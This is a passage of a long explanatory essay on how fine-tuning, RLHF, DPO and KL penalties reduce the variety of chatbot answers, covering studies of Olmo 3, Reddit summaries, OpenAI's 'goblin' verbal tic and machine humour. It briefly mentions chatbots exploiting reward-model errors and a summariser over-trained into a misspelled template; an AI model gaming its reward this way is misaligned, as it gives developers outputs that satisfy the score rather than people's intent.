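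Chakraborty and colleagues attributed the neglect of minorities to the use of one reward model for people with different tastes, but the bias found by Xiao and colleagues remains even if the reward model represents everyone's preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with other common measures of distance doesn't remove this bias. Stopping training early reduces it, but training still moves the chatbot towards a biased result.

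To check how unevenly starting models spread probability, Xiao and colleagues generated two answers to each prompt with Llama 2 7B and the older OPT-1.3B. In many pairs, the starting model gave one answer nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that length is responsible, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The finding is therefore weak evidence about opinions, since two answers of different lengths can make the same point and still have very different probabilities as exact texts. A better test would group answers by what they say and compare the groups.

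Matching the labellers' split is also a debatable goal for a chatbot. For a coffee joke, telling the minority's favourite a quarter of the time seems fair. But if 10 per cent of labellers prefer an answer that gets the capital of France wrong, the chatbot shouldn't give that answer one time in ten. The formula is the same whether labellers differ in taste or some of them are wrong.

### What DPO changes

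In theory, DPO has the same ideal result as training with a reward model. It replaces the reward model's score with an expression found by solving the closed-form solution for the reward, leaving out a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Everything derived above about the ideal result therefore applies to DPO too.

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. If labellers judged each pair many times, the recorded wins would show when a preference was only 52 to 48. Most datasets contain one verdict per pair, so that preference looks like 100 to 0. The training loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, to 0.05 at 3 points and 0.007 at 5, so nothing in that pair alone stops the chatbot from pushing the losing answer's probability towards zero. Reward models face the same problem, but RLHF then restrains the chatbot with a separate KL penalty, measured on its own answers.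 In DPO, only similar pairs with opposite verdicts and early stopping limit the effect.

DPO also depends only on the difference between the two answers in a pair. Both can become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to answers that no labeller has compared, which might be more varied or less. Xiao and colleagues cite several studies in which DPO aligned models less well than RLHF with a reward model, possibly because the answers in the fixed pairs differ from those the chatbot gives after training. That evidence is about quality, and we can't tell from the mathematics alone which method leaves more variety.

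### Does the KL penalty protect variety?

Several researchers make the opposite claim, that the KL penalty prevents collapse. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give the fullest argument in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that without a penalty, the chatbot that maximised reward would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, training resembles updating a belief, where the starting model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence and the trained chatbot is the updated belief. In their view, this explains how RLHF maintains the original model's fluency and diversity.

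In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to detect them. They argue that KL penalties prevent either model from collapsing by keeping the probability of every possible action above zero.

The premise is correct, because multiplying a positive starting probability by an exponential never gives zero. But an answer can keep a non-zero probability and still be too rare for anyone to notice. In the egg example, the playful answer keeps some probability at every β in the table. If a user asks 16 times, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 95 per cent at a β of 0.05 and about half a per cent at 0.01. If its disadvantage were 10^43 to one, no user would ever see it.

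Korbak and colleagues and GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same closed-form solution. Korbak's group compares using the penalty with having none, while GX-Chen's group examines the solution at the settings developers use. In Bayesian terms, dividing the reward by a very small β treats the reward model as almost infallible evidence, which can overwhelm the prior even though the prior still counts in theory. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the second paper, says that under common settings such as a weak penalty, the objective causes collapse whichever algorithm one uses. At a β of 1, the same objective can leave plenty of variety.

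The KL penalty may protect long answers more than short ones. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers models that learn to reason from the majority vote of their own answers. It proves that if collapsing the reasoning to force agreement changes a constant fraction of the tokens, the KL penalty grows at least in proportion to the reasoning's length.

The same logic applies to stories. Suppose the starting model assigns a probability of one half to each token of a particular 200-token story. A chatbot that told only that story would incur a penalty of 139 times β, which is 6.9 points of reward when β is 0.05 but only 0.14 when β is 0.001. The larger penalty would make training very unlikely to produce a chatbot that repeats one story word for word.

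The penalty for repeating an idea is much smaller than the penalty for repeating wording. If one in a hundred of the starting model's stories is about a lonely lighthouse keeper, writing only those stories, in all their original variety of wording, incurs a penalty of 4.6 times β, or 0.23 points at a β of 0.05, however long the stories are. The penalty therefore preserves variety in wording much better than variety in content. A chatbot could keep the penalty low while writing sixteen differently phrased versions of one plot, which would score well on lexical diversity and badly on semantic diversity.

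Some practitioners doubt that the KL penalty was meant to protect variety. In the comments on *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post by Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn, one reader says that people usually add KL or entropy terms to prevent collapse. Another replies that the KL term mainly keeps each update small and helps with collapse only incidentally. Developers who set β to keep training stable have no particular reason to choose a value that preserves variety.

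### How closely real training follows the theory

The closed-form solution describes a chatbot that fully maximises the objective. It assumes unlimited training and a model flexible enough to give every answer exactly the right probability. Real training stops much earlier, often deliberately, because too much optimisation leads chatbots to exploit the reward model's errors. Stopping early usually leaves a chatbot more varied than the formula predicts, although the experiment with 1 and 2 shows that training can also make it less varied than predicted.

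The course of training matters as well as its end point. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why Anthropic's researchers found that reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a chatbot uses the same parameters for all of them. If it learns to drop whimsical asides when answering cooking questions, it may also drop them when answering gardening questions, even if no labeller judged any of those answers.

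A test on realistic prompts produced much milder effects than the extreme calculations suggest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model on conversations from real users, then measured its answers to creative questions. With two standard algorithms, semantic diversity fell from 0.22 to 0.19, while lexical diversity rose from 0.41 to about 0.50. The number of meaningfully different answers per question stayed at 4.0 with one algorithm and fell to 3.9 with the other, well within the margin of error. Qwen3-1.7B had already been through post-training, so it may have lost much of its variety before the experiment began.

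Turner developed his argument believing that RLHF made chatbots repetitive. By the time he published it, experimental evidence had persuaded him that RLHF was less to blame than he had thought, though he still considered the mathematics correct under its assumptions.

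## Where in training variety is lost

To find out how much of a real chatbot's lost variety comes from preference training, researchers need to compare versions of the same model saved before and after each training stage, because mathematics alone can't settle the question. The few such comparisons suggest that supervised fine-tuning often removes more variety than preference training does, especially in stories. They also show that preference training removes a great deal of variety when fine-tuning has left enough to remove. Many people blamed RLHF before any of this evidence existed, partly because they were mistaken about one model.

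### A mistake about one model

In 2022, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post by a researcher who writes as janus, reported that text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered to developers before ChatGPT, gave less varied answers than the older base model davinci. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there was no one answer to the question, and it often gave a single next token a probability above 99 per cent. Davinci's answers varied widely. When asked for a random whole number up to 100, davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

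A lower temperature would also make answers more alike, so janus tried raising it. At 1.4 the answers about bugs barely changed, and at 1.9 they became incoherent, with no range of varied but sensible answers in between. In another test, janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue from there. The continuation usually fitted the new wording for a while, then returned to the same closing sentence, that it is up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. Janus calls such endings attractors.

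janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title. Several credible sources then told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. According to the corrected post, janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had questioned the assumption. It later emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to imitate answers that people had rated highly. Human preferences had therefore shaped the model through the choice of examples to imitate, not through a reward model.

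Researchers at Conjecture, the company where janus had done the work, then tried text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. It did not show the strong preference for 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model, davinci, was not consistently less predictable than the trained models. The researchers also tested a story from the original post in which text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator walk out. Six of davinci's ten continuations also ended with someone leaving, although they had used a low temperature of 0.3, which makes repetition more likely. They knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than fine-tuning does.

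The reply weakened the case against RLHF but did not rule it out as a cause. A model's choice of random numbers is a poor guide to the variety of its stories, and the researchers measured only how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token. A model could have many options for each word and still end every story with a wedding. *Mysteries of mode collapse* also describes a case that did involve RLHF, in which OpenAI researchers trained a summariser too hard against a reward model and its summaries came to follow one template, with misspellings such as "postponees". Both RLHF and imitation of highly rated answers can evidently cause collapse, but neither case shows how much each contributes in an ordinary chatbot.

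### RLHF on Reddit summaries

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared a model before and after RLHF. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then trained it further with RLHF on about 64,000 human comparisons. Because the RLHF model started as the fine-tuned one, any difference between the two comes from the RLHF stage. GPT-4 rated the RLHF model's summaries higher, but its sixteen summaries of each post were much more alike than the fine-tuned model's.

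They repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of models from Meta. The largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, had these scores:

| Measure | After fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity, same post | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Semantic diversity, same post | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Lexical diversity, different posts | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Semantic diversity, different posts | 0.73 | 0.73 |

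After RLHF, this model wrote nearly the same summary of a given post every time, while its summaries of different posts stayed as varied as before. The smallest OPT model also lost some variety across posts, with semantic diversity falling from 0.73 to 0.63, and LLaMA lost a little too. Kirk and colleagues take this as evidence that RLHF makes a model favour one kind of text whatever the prompt. But the effect was weak in their experiments, and absent by these two measures in the largest OPT model.

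To test whether the reward model's preferences reduce variety on their own, without reinforcement learning, the researchers had the fine-tuned LLaMA model write sixteen summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest reward. The chosen summaries were about as varied across posts as ordinary ones, or more so, which suggests that the reward model's preferences alone don't make summaries alike. But picking the best of sixteen is only a mild form of selection. It can make a summary at most sixteen times as likely as before, while reinforcement learning has no such limit.

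When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty, variety within each post fell, and quality generally fell too. This contradicts the theory of sharpening, under which a stronger penalty should keep the chatbot closer to the more varied model it started from. They do not explain the result, which is hard to reconcile with the formula unless training ended far from the optimum that the formula describes.

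The study also compared the quality of answers to general instructions, which are closer to what people ask chatbots. But it measured diversity only on summaries, because early tests on instructions had shown no meaningful difference in variety between the fine-tuned and RLHF models. The researchers suspect that their measures work badly on long answers, especially as RLHF makes answers longer. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have already removed the variety, because the fine-tuned model had learned by imitating the answers of a single model, text-davinci-003. The evidence that RLHF on human preferences drastically reduces variety therefore comes from one narrow task, summarization.

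### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared more training stages on a wider range of tasks. They studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all trained from the same base model by one of three routes.

The Think models reason before they answer. Their developers fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then applied DPO with about 200,000 preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct models, which answer directly, went through the same three stages, but with about 2.2 million fine-tuning examples from several sources, including three GPT models, and about 260,000 preference pairs. For the six RL-Zero models, the developers skipped fine-tuning and DPO and applied reinforcement learning to the base model.

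The fifteen tasks include news summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Averaged over all of them, semantic diversity changed at each stage by these percentages of the base model's score:

| Route | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

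The full Instruct and Think routes both end with about a third of the original variety, but they lose it at different points. DPO, the only stage that uses preference data, accounts for about a third of the total loss in Instruct and very little of it in Think. This is partly because less variety remained in Think when DPO began, but DPO also removed a smaller share of what remained, about 11 per cent compared with about 37 per cent in Instruct.

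The averages hide large differences between tasks. When the Instruct models summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles, fine-tuning removed 20 per cent of the base model's variety and DPO removed another 53. On questions about contested topics, fine-tuning removed 65 per cent and DPO another 11. On school mathematics problems, DPO added 21 points of variety and reinforcement learning then removed 37.

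These differences may explain why earlier researchers disagreed about where variety is lost. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony and colleagues traced the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step in 2024. A year later, Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop in storytelling at DPO, and Dang and colleagues blamed fine-tuning for the loss in reasoning, by the same account. All of them could be right about the models they studied if the loss depends on the task and on the data used at each stage.

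### What the comparison leaves mixed together

The three routes are not a clean experiment, because Olmo 3's developers designed them to produce good models, not to isolate causes. Fine-tuning on the Instruct route started from the already fine-tuned Think model instead of the base model. Variety fell from 100 per cent in the base model to 38 after the first round of fine-tuning, rose to 62 after the second, and fell to 39 after DPO. The −38 in the table therefore combines a 62-point loss with a 24-point recovery. Karouzos and colleagues credit the recovery mainly to the broader range of sources in the second round, but accept that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own. DPO then removed nearly all of the recovered variety. Newly restored variety may be easier to remove, which would make preference training look more harmful here than it would be in an ordinary pipeline.

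The two routes also used different preference data. Only the Instruct pairs included conversations of several turns and verdicts from a GPT model. Karouzos and colleagues think that the amount of variety left after fine-tuning matters more than this difference, and their scores for individual tasks allow a rough check. If they are right, DPO should have similar effects on the two routes wherever the fine-tuned models were about equally varied:

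| Task | Think, before and after DPO | Instruct, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.240 → 0.205 (−15%) | 0.276 → 0.225 (−18%) |
| Instructions about format | 0.191 → 0.165 (−14%) | 0.172 → 0.154 (−10%) |
| Requests from real users | 0.160 → 0.154 (−4%) | 0.129 → 0.122 (−5%) |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.090 → 0.064 (−29%) | 0.282 → 0.083 (−71%) |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.095 → 0.076 (−20%) | 0.218 → 0.068 (−69%) |

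Instruct and Think had similar starting scores in the first three rows and lost similar amounts of variety. In the last two, Instruct began with far more variety and lost far more. This fits their explanation, with some exceptions. On one set of programming exercises, for example, the starting scores were only 0.03 apart, yet DPO cut Instruct's variety by a third and left Think's almost unchanged. A proper test would apply each set of preference pairs to both fine-tuned models.

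People judged hardly any of the pairs in either set, so neither can show how human preferences affect variety. About half of the pairs in the Instruct data come from delta learning, which labels the stronger model's answer as the better one. If labellers' typicality bias is a major cause of collapse, its effect would be largely absent from this study's results. Kirk and colleagues used human judgements, but only of summaries. Neither study measured how human preferences about jokes, stories or everyday conversation affect the range of a chatbot's output.

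Preference training can also affect a model indirectly, through the examples used to fine-tune it. The GPT models that wrote examples for Instruct had been through preference training, so a model that imitates them may copy habits that this training produced. Some of the variety lost in fine-tuning could therefore come from the GPT models' preference training, much as text-davinci-002 absorbed people's ratings by imitating the answers they liked. Karouzos and colleagues instead attribute the steep fall in Think to the narrow range of its 2.3 million examples, which came from two related models that write in similar ways. Both explanations may be true. Fine-tuning the same base model on examples by many human writers would help to tell them apart, but the Olmo 3 family has no such version.

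The reinforcement learning stage in the two full routes isn't direct evidence about RLHF, because its rewards come from automatic checks. The RL-Zero models show that reinforcement learning doesn't always destroy variety, but they also improved much less. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of the school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for the final Think model. Some of them also lost much of their variety on particular tasks. On a set of open-ended instructions, the version trained on general tasks lost half of the base model's semantic diversity, and an AI judge preferred its answers to the base model's 77 per cent of the time. The version trained to follow formatting instructions lost nearly as much diversity, but the judge preferred its answers only 33 per cent of the time, so losing variety doesn't guarantee better answers.

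It is also unclear whether the trained models score lower because they write longer answers than the base model. Karouzos and colleagues report that length doesn't explain their results, but their check, which compares the average length and variety of answers across tasks, doesn't settle this. Temperature is a smaller concern. Sampling the base model at its recommended settings, including a temperature of 1, gave semantic diversity scores about 14 per cent higher than the study's settings did, so using them would make the measured losses slightly larger.

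### Does reasoning first make answers alike?

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models give uniform answers because they write out their reasoning first. They made the models skip the reasoning and answer at once, and report that variety didn't recover on any task. They conclude that training had built the sameness into the model.

Their detailed scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries. Switching off the final Think model's reasoning doubled the semantic diversity of its Reddit post summaries from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, diversity rose from 0.09 to 0.22.

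Without reasoning, the model's summaries were more varied but much worse. The share of its CNN and Daily Mail summaries that an AI judge preferred to the reference versions fell from 98 to 50 per cent. Stories changed much less. Their semantic diversity rose from 0.20 to 0.25, still less than half the base model's 0.54, and their win rate against the base model's stories fell from 97 to 93 per cent. The researchers suggest that reasoning may impose a narrative template on the stories, but most of the sameness evidently comes from something else.

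### Stories lose most of their variety early

Stories are the task in the study closest to creative work. The fall from 6.9 distinct stories to about 2.6, and the AI judge's strong preference for the finished chatbots, compare only the two ends of the pipeline. The intermediate versions show when each change happened:

| Stage | Distinct stories out of 16 (Think) | Distinct stories out of 16 (Instruct) | Wins against base (Think) | Wins against base (Instruct) |
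|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.9 | 6.9 | – | – |
| After fine-tuning | 2.9 | 3.2 | 96.8% | 93.1% |
| After DPO | 2.6 | 2.8 | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.6 | 2.6 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

Almost all of the loss happened before either model was trained on preference pairs. Of the 4.3 distinct stories that disappeared in Instruct, fine-tuning removed 3.7, DPO 0.4 and reinforcement learning 0.2. The improvement in the judge's ratings also came early. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's variety, and the judge rated their stories only about as highly as the base model's, which suggests that their training hardly affected storytelling.

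Karouzos and colleagues compared every version only with the base model, so the win rates can't show how much DPO improved the stories. If a model already beats the base model 97 times out of 100, its next version can barely raise that rate, even if it is far better. Comparing the fine-tuned model's stories directly with the DPO model's would show how much readers benefited from DPO, which could then be weighed against the loss of 0.3 or 0.4 distinct stories.

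In this family of models, preference data directly accounts for less than a tenth of the variety lost in stories. The share may well be larger in commercial chatbots, whose makers collect more human preferences and train on them over many rounds.

### Fewer answers, or fewer bad ones?

All of these figures include variety among bad answers as well as good ones. The strongest evidence against the idea that preference training makes models less diverse is a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues, cited by Karouzos and colleagues. It found that preference-tuned models retain more diversity among high-quality outputs.

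A model can produce more distinct good answers even as its overall variety falls. In a hypothetical example, a base model asked for a coffee joke sixteen times might produce sixteen different texts, of which only three are jokes that work. A chatbot might produce sixteen working jokes, but only four different ones, each told four times. The chatbot's output is far more repetitive, but it contains four different good jokes instead of three.

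A similar calculation is possible on real answers from Olmo 3, because Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers alone. In mathematics, 57 to 64 per cent of the diversity loss remained among these answers. For MBPP, a set of programming exercises, they report 38 per cent, but subtracting their published scores gives 62 to 65 per cent, so 38 per cent is probably the share of the loss due to removed errors. These comparisons are approximate because they use only problems with at least two correct answers, and a weak model has fewer such problems, which are probably the easier ones.

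The correct answers of the finished models are more alike than the base model's correct answers, which seems to contradict Shypula and colleagues. But the finished models also give many more correct answers. To take account of both, one can pick two of a model's answers to the same problem at random, score the pair by its semantic distance if both are correct, and score it zero otherwise. Multiplying the chance that both are correct by the average distance between correct answers gives a rough estimate, which treats all problems as equally hard:

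| Task | Both answers correct, base → Think | Distance between correct answers, base → Think | Combined score, base → Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 27% → 86% | 0.135 → 0.050 | 0.037 → 0.043 |
| Geometry | 5% → 26% | 0.145 → 0.091 | 0.008 → 0.024 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 4% → 19% | 0.196 → 0.064 | 0.007 → 0.012 |
| Instructions about format | 20% → 62% | 0.333 → 0.187 | 0.067 → 0.117 |

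By this measure the finished model scores higher on all four tasks, even though its correct answers are more alike. Which finding matters depends on how people use the model. A programmer who generates sixteen solutions and tests them all benefits from having more correct ones. When thousands of students each ask for one essay plan, the number of good plans matters less than how similar they are.

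Variety among correct answers has practical value too. On another programming test, HumanEval, Think solved 88 per cent of problems at the first attempt and Instruct solved 81 per cent. Given sixteen attempts, Instruct solved 98 per cent and Think 96 per cent, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to Think repeating much the same solution. In algebra, they compared an RL-Zero model to the Think model with its reasoning switched off. Both were right about 49 per cent of the time at the first attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

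These comparisons between base and finished models combine all the stages. To see what preference training does to good answers, one has to look at the versions just before and just after DPO. In Instruct, the results were mostly unfavourable:

| Task | Correct answers, before → after DPO | Distance between correct answers, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 73% → 77% | 0.098 → 0.137 |
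| Algebra | 56% → 51% | 0.110 → 0.067 |
| Geometry | 26% → 23% | 0.140 → 0.082 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 32% → 33% | 0.098 → 0.059 |
| Instructions about format | 79% → 79% | 0.171 → 0.155 |

In algebra and geometry, DPO left the model with slightly fewer correct answers and made them about 40 per cent more alike. Removing errors can't explain the added similarity. In school mathematics, by contrast, DPO led to more correct answers and more variety among them. In Think, DPO changed the variety of correct answers only a little, and increased it on three of these five tasks. Preference training can evidently make correct answers more alike without producing more of them, but it doesn't do so in every task or model.

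Researchers can't yet repeat this comparison for stories, where it would matter most, because there is no agreed test for whether a story is good enough to count. They could use an AI judge to pass or fail each story, then measure variety among those that pass. But if the judge scores familiar writing higher, it would fail some unusual stories that should count.

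## What happens when playfulness itself is rewarded

Developers who want a more playful chatbot can reward playfulness directly. OpenAI did this for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, and its models began to mention goblins in unrelated answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces these mentions to the reward. This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't include the data outsiders would need to check it.

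### From one personality to every conversation

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in how it talked to them. The company investigated the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Most of the uses were metaphors, and OpenAI wasn't especially alarmed.

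The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI checked which conversations the goblins appeared in. Many were with users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. This personality relied partly on a system prompt (instructions that the developer places before the conversation) that told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it. The prompt may explain some of this, although the parts that OpenAI has published don't mention goblins.

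To find out whether training was also responsible, OpenAI compared answers the model wrote to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher or how it built the reward, so the preference for these words could have come from labellers, an AI judge or a written rubric.

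Even a small bonus could have a large effect. Suppose that 1 per cent of Nerdy answers mention a goblin before training, and that these answers earn an extra 0.1 points. The formula for the optimal chatbot implies that their share would rise to 7 per cent at a β of 0.05 and to more than 99 per cent at a β of 0.01.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that creature words rose during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins had risen from 10 to 20 per cent, the share of other answers mentioning them might have risen from 0.13 to 0.25 per cent. The model uses the same parameters in both cases, so a habit learned in one can easily appear in the other.

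Later training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples to use the word even more readily.

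OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality option, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, as one would expect if it learned the habit from its fine-tuning data.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Creature words would also rise in parallel if a separate reward, applied to all conversations, favoured them. OpenAI reports that the Nerdy reward stood out from the other signals, which counts against that alternative. However, it doesn't report training the same model without the Nerdy reward to see whether it stopped mentioning goblins. It also doesn't explain why the reward favoured goblins.

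OpenAI wanted playful language, and the model learned to use "goblin", a word that often comes with it. The word fits into almost any answer, whereas a joke that suits the subject is harder to write. One "little goblin" can be charming, as OpenAI says, but much of the charm is surprise, which soon wears off for a regular reader. The reward may have made individual answers more playful while making answers more alike overall. OpenAI counted only particular words, so its figures don't show how the reward affected the rest of the model's humour.

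### The fixes and their critics

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered out training examples that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training, so for that model OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The instruction, printed in full in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other animals or creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

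A forum post from the following week, *the goblins are the paperclips*, dismisses the fix as asking the model nicely. That is fair for GPT-5.5 in Codex, but it leaves out the changes to the reward and the data. The title refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a system that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can into them. The post argues that a reward's effects can spread beyond the intended setting through shared parameters, without any planning by the model. It doesn't claim that ChatGPT is dangerous in the way Bostrom's system is.

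The post also points out that people noticed the problem only because it involved a single noun, which anyone can search for. A reward could just as easily change how a chatbot frames a question or lays out an answer, and these changes are much harder to spot. Even though "rather than" is easy to search for, only a systematic count showed how far the phrase had spread in research papers. The post also claims that such leaks are probably far more common than the known cases, which is a reasonable guess, but it gives no data to support this.

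Banning words also has drawbacks. Taken literally, the Codex instruction rules out most whimsical remarks about animals, including good ones. Filtering by word doesn't stop a new reward for playful style from making the model overuse a different word. Some people liked the goblins, too. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* expresses a wish that OpenAI not use its new tools for removing such quirks, and that AI stay weird.

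### Twenty-five jokes

ChatGPT's jokes were highly repetitive in its first months. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from it from January to March 2023. They worded the request in ten different ways and started a new conversation each time. Just over 90 per cent of the jokes were versions of the same 25. The most common, about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field, appeared 140 times, and the top four made up half the total.

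All 25 jokes were already online in the same words. All but one of the 1,008 jokes had a question-and-answer form. When ChatGPT changed a stock joke, the result didn't always work. In one of the 25, a man puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash. In a variation, he puts his money in the blender because he wants to make time fly, which would make sense only if he were blending a watch.

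The count doesn't show that preference training caused the repetition. Jentzsch and Kersting had no access to the base model, and these jokes are so widespread that any model trained to predict text would assign them high probability. Typicality bias could have made them even more common. The count also describes a system from early 2023, and nobody appears to have published the same count for a current chatbot.

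### Humour in current models

More recent tests usually give the model a headline or a pair of words, which rules out most stock jokes. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), an entry in a joke-writing competition for language models, includes jokes by three models about a headline on the EU's botched attempt to regulate AI. In GPT-5's joke, visitors to the website with the rules must prove they aren't robots, and only the robot gets in. In Gemini 3 Pro's, killer robots have to accept cookies before they can fire. Claude Sonnet 4.5's joke suggests that an algorithm wrote the whole plan as a joke.

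None of these is an old pun, although GPT-5 and Gemini both joked about the annoyances of using websites. Given the words "hammer" and "laptop", GPT-5 wrote about someone who gets out soap and a towel for a "clean install". Another model had someone use a hammer to chip the ice off a frozen screen. Both jokes take technical support language literally. Two examples are far too few to measure variety, but they show how models can write new jokes with the same formula.

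Comparing models on humour is difficult because many studies rely on automated judges, and any unusual preferences those judges have will affect the rankings. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) ran an automated tournament between nine models and ranked them by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to their wins. Models specially trained for humour did as well as much larger ones. *HumorGen* (2026) covers 15 models, but its human check consisted of three people judging 60 pairs of jokes.

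In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) compared the tastes of models and people using *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players complete a prompt with the funniest available card. They took 4,947 rounds from an online version in which a person had chosen one of ten cards. They gave each round twice, with the cards reordered, to five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

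The models picked the same card as the person 13 to 18 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Always picking the most popular card would have matched the person 19 per cent of the time. Two different models picked the same card much more often, in 21 to 45 per cent of rounds. Only one person played each round, so the data don't show how often two people would agree. If two people would agree around 20 per cent of the time, the best model predicts a person's choice almost as well as another person would, but the models' agreement with one another would still be unusually high.

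Some of their choices had little to do with how well a card fitted the prompt. DeepSeek favoured the third card in the list and Grok the last. Fettach and colleagues also built simple statistical models that used only the position and topic of each card. These predicted over a third of the choices made by Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini.

All the models except GPT chose cards involving bodily humour 31 to 40 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for people, and they also chose sexual themes more often than people did. But all five models picked cards about politics and society about half as often as people did, and cards about identity less than half as often. Safety training on particular subjects might explain this, but the study didn't include base models, so it can't show where the difference arose. If developers used models like these to reward humour, training would favour the jokes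 the models agree on, which may not be the ones people find funniest.

### Learning from cartoon captions

Readers of the *New Yorker* rate entries to its weekly cartoon caption contest, which provides a large supply of human judgements of humour. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) proposed using caption-ranking models to provide the feedback for RLHF. In *Humor in AI* (2024), Zhang, Jain and colleagues then released more than 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions from eight years of the contest.

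They also used the ratings to train models to write captions, with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, and concluded that RLHF and DPO have limits in creative tasks. A shortage of humour data therefore can't have been the only obstacle to writing good captions. The leading GPT-4 and Claude models of 2024 also wrote weaker captions than the best human contestants.

Models have made more progress at judging captions. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) used 279 contests for training and 100 for testing, and combined better descriptions of the cartoons, explanations of the jokes and fine-tuning on the crowd's preferences. It reports that accuracy at ranking captions rose to 82.4 per cent, from 67 per cent in earlier work, and matched that of well-known human experts. Asking the model to adopt the tastes of particular groups made little difference.

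A judge this accurate could in principle serve as a reward model for humour. But it was tested on human-written captions, while reinforcement learning would train a chatbot to produce whatever the judge scored highest, including captions unlike any in the contest. A reward for nerdiness came to favour goblins in this way. Pooled ratings can also penalise divisive captions, so a reward model that matched the crowd's taste perfectly still wouldn't suit every kind of humour.

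### What comedians object to

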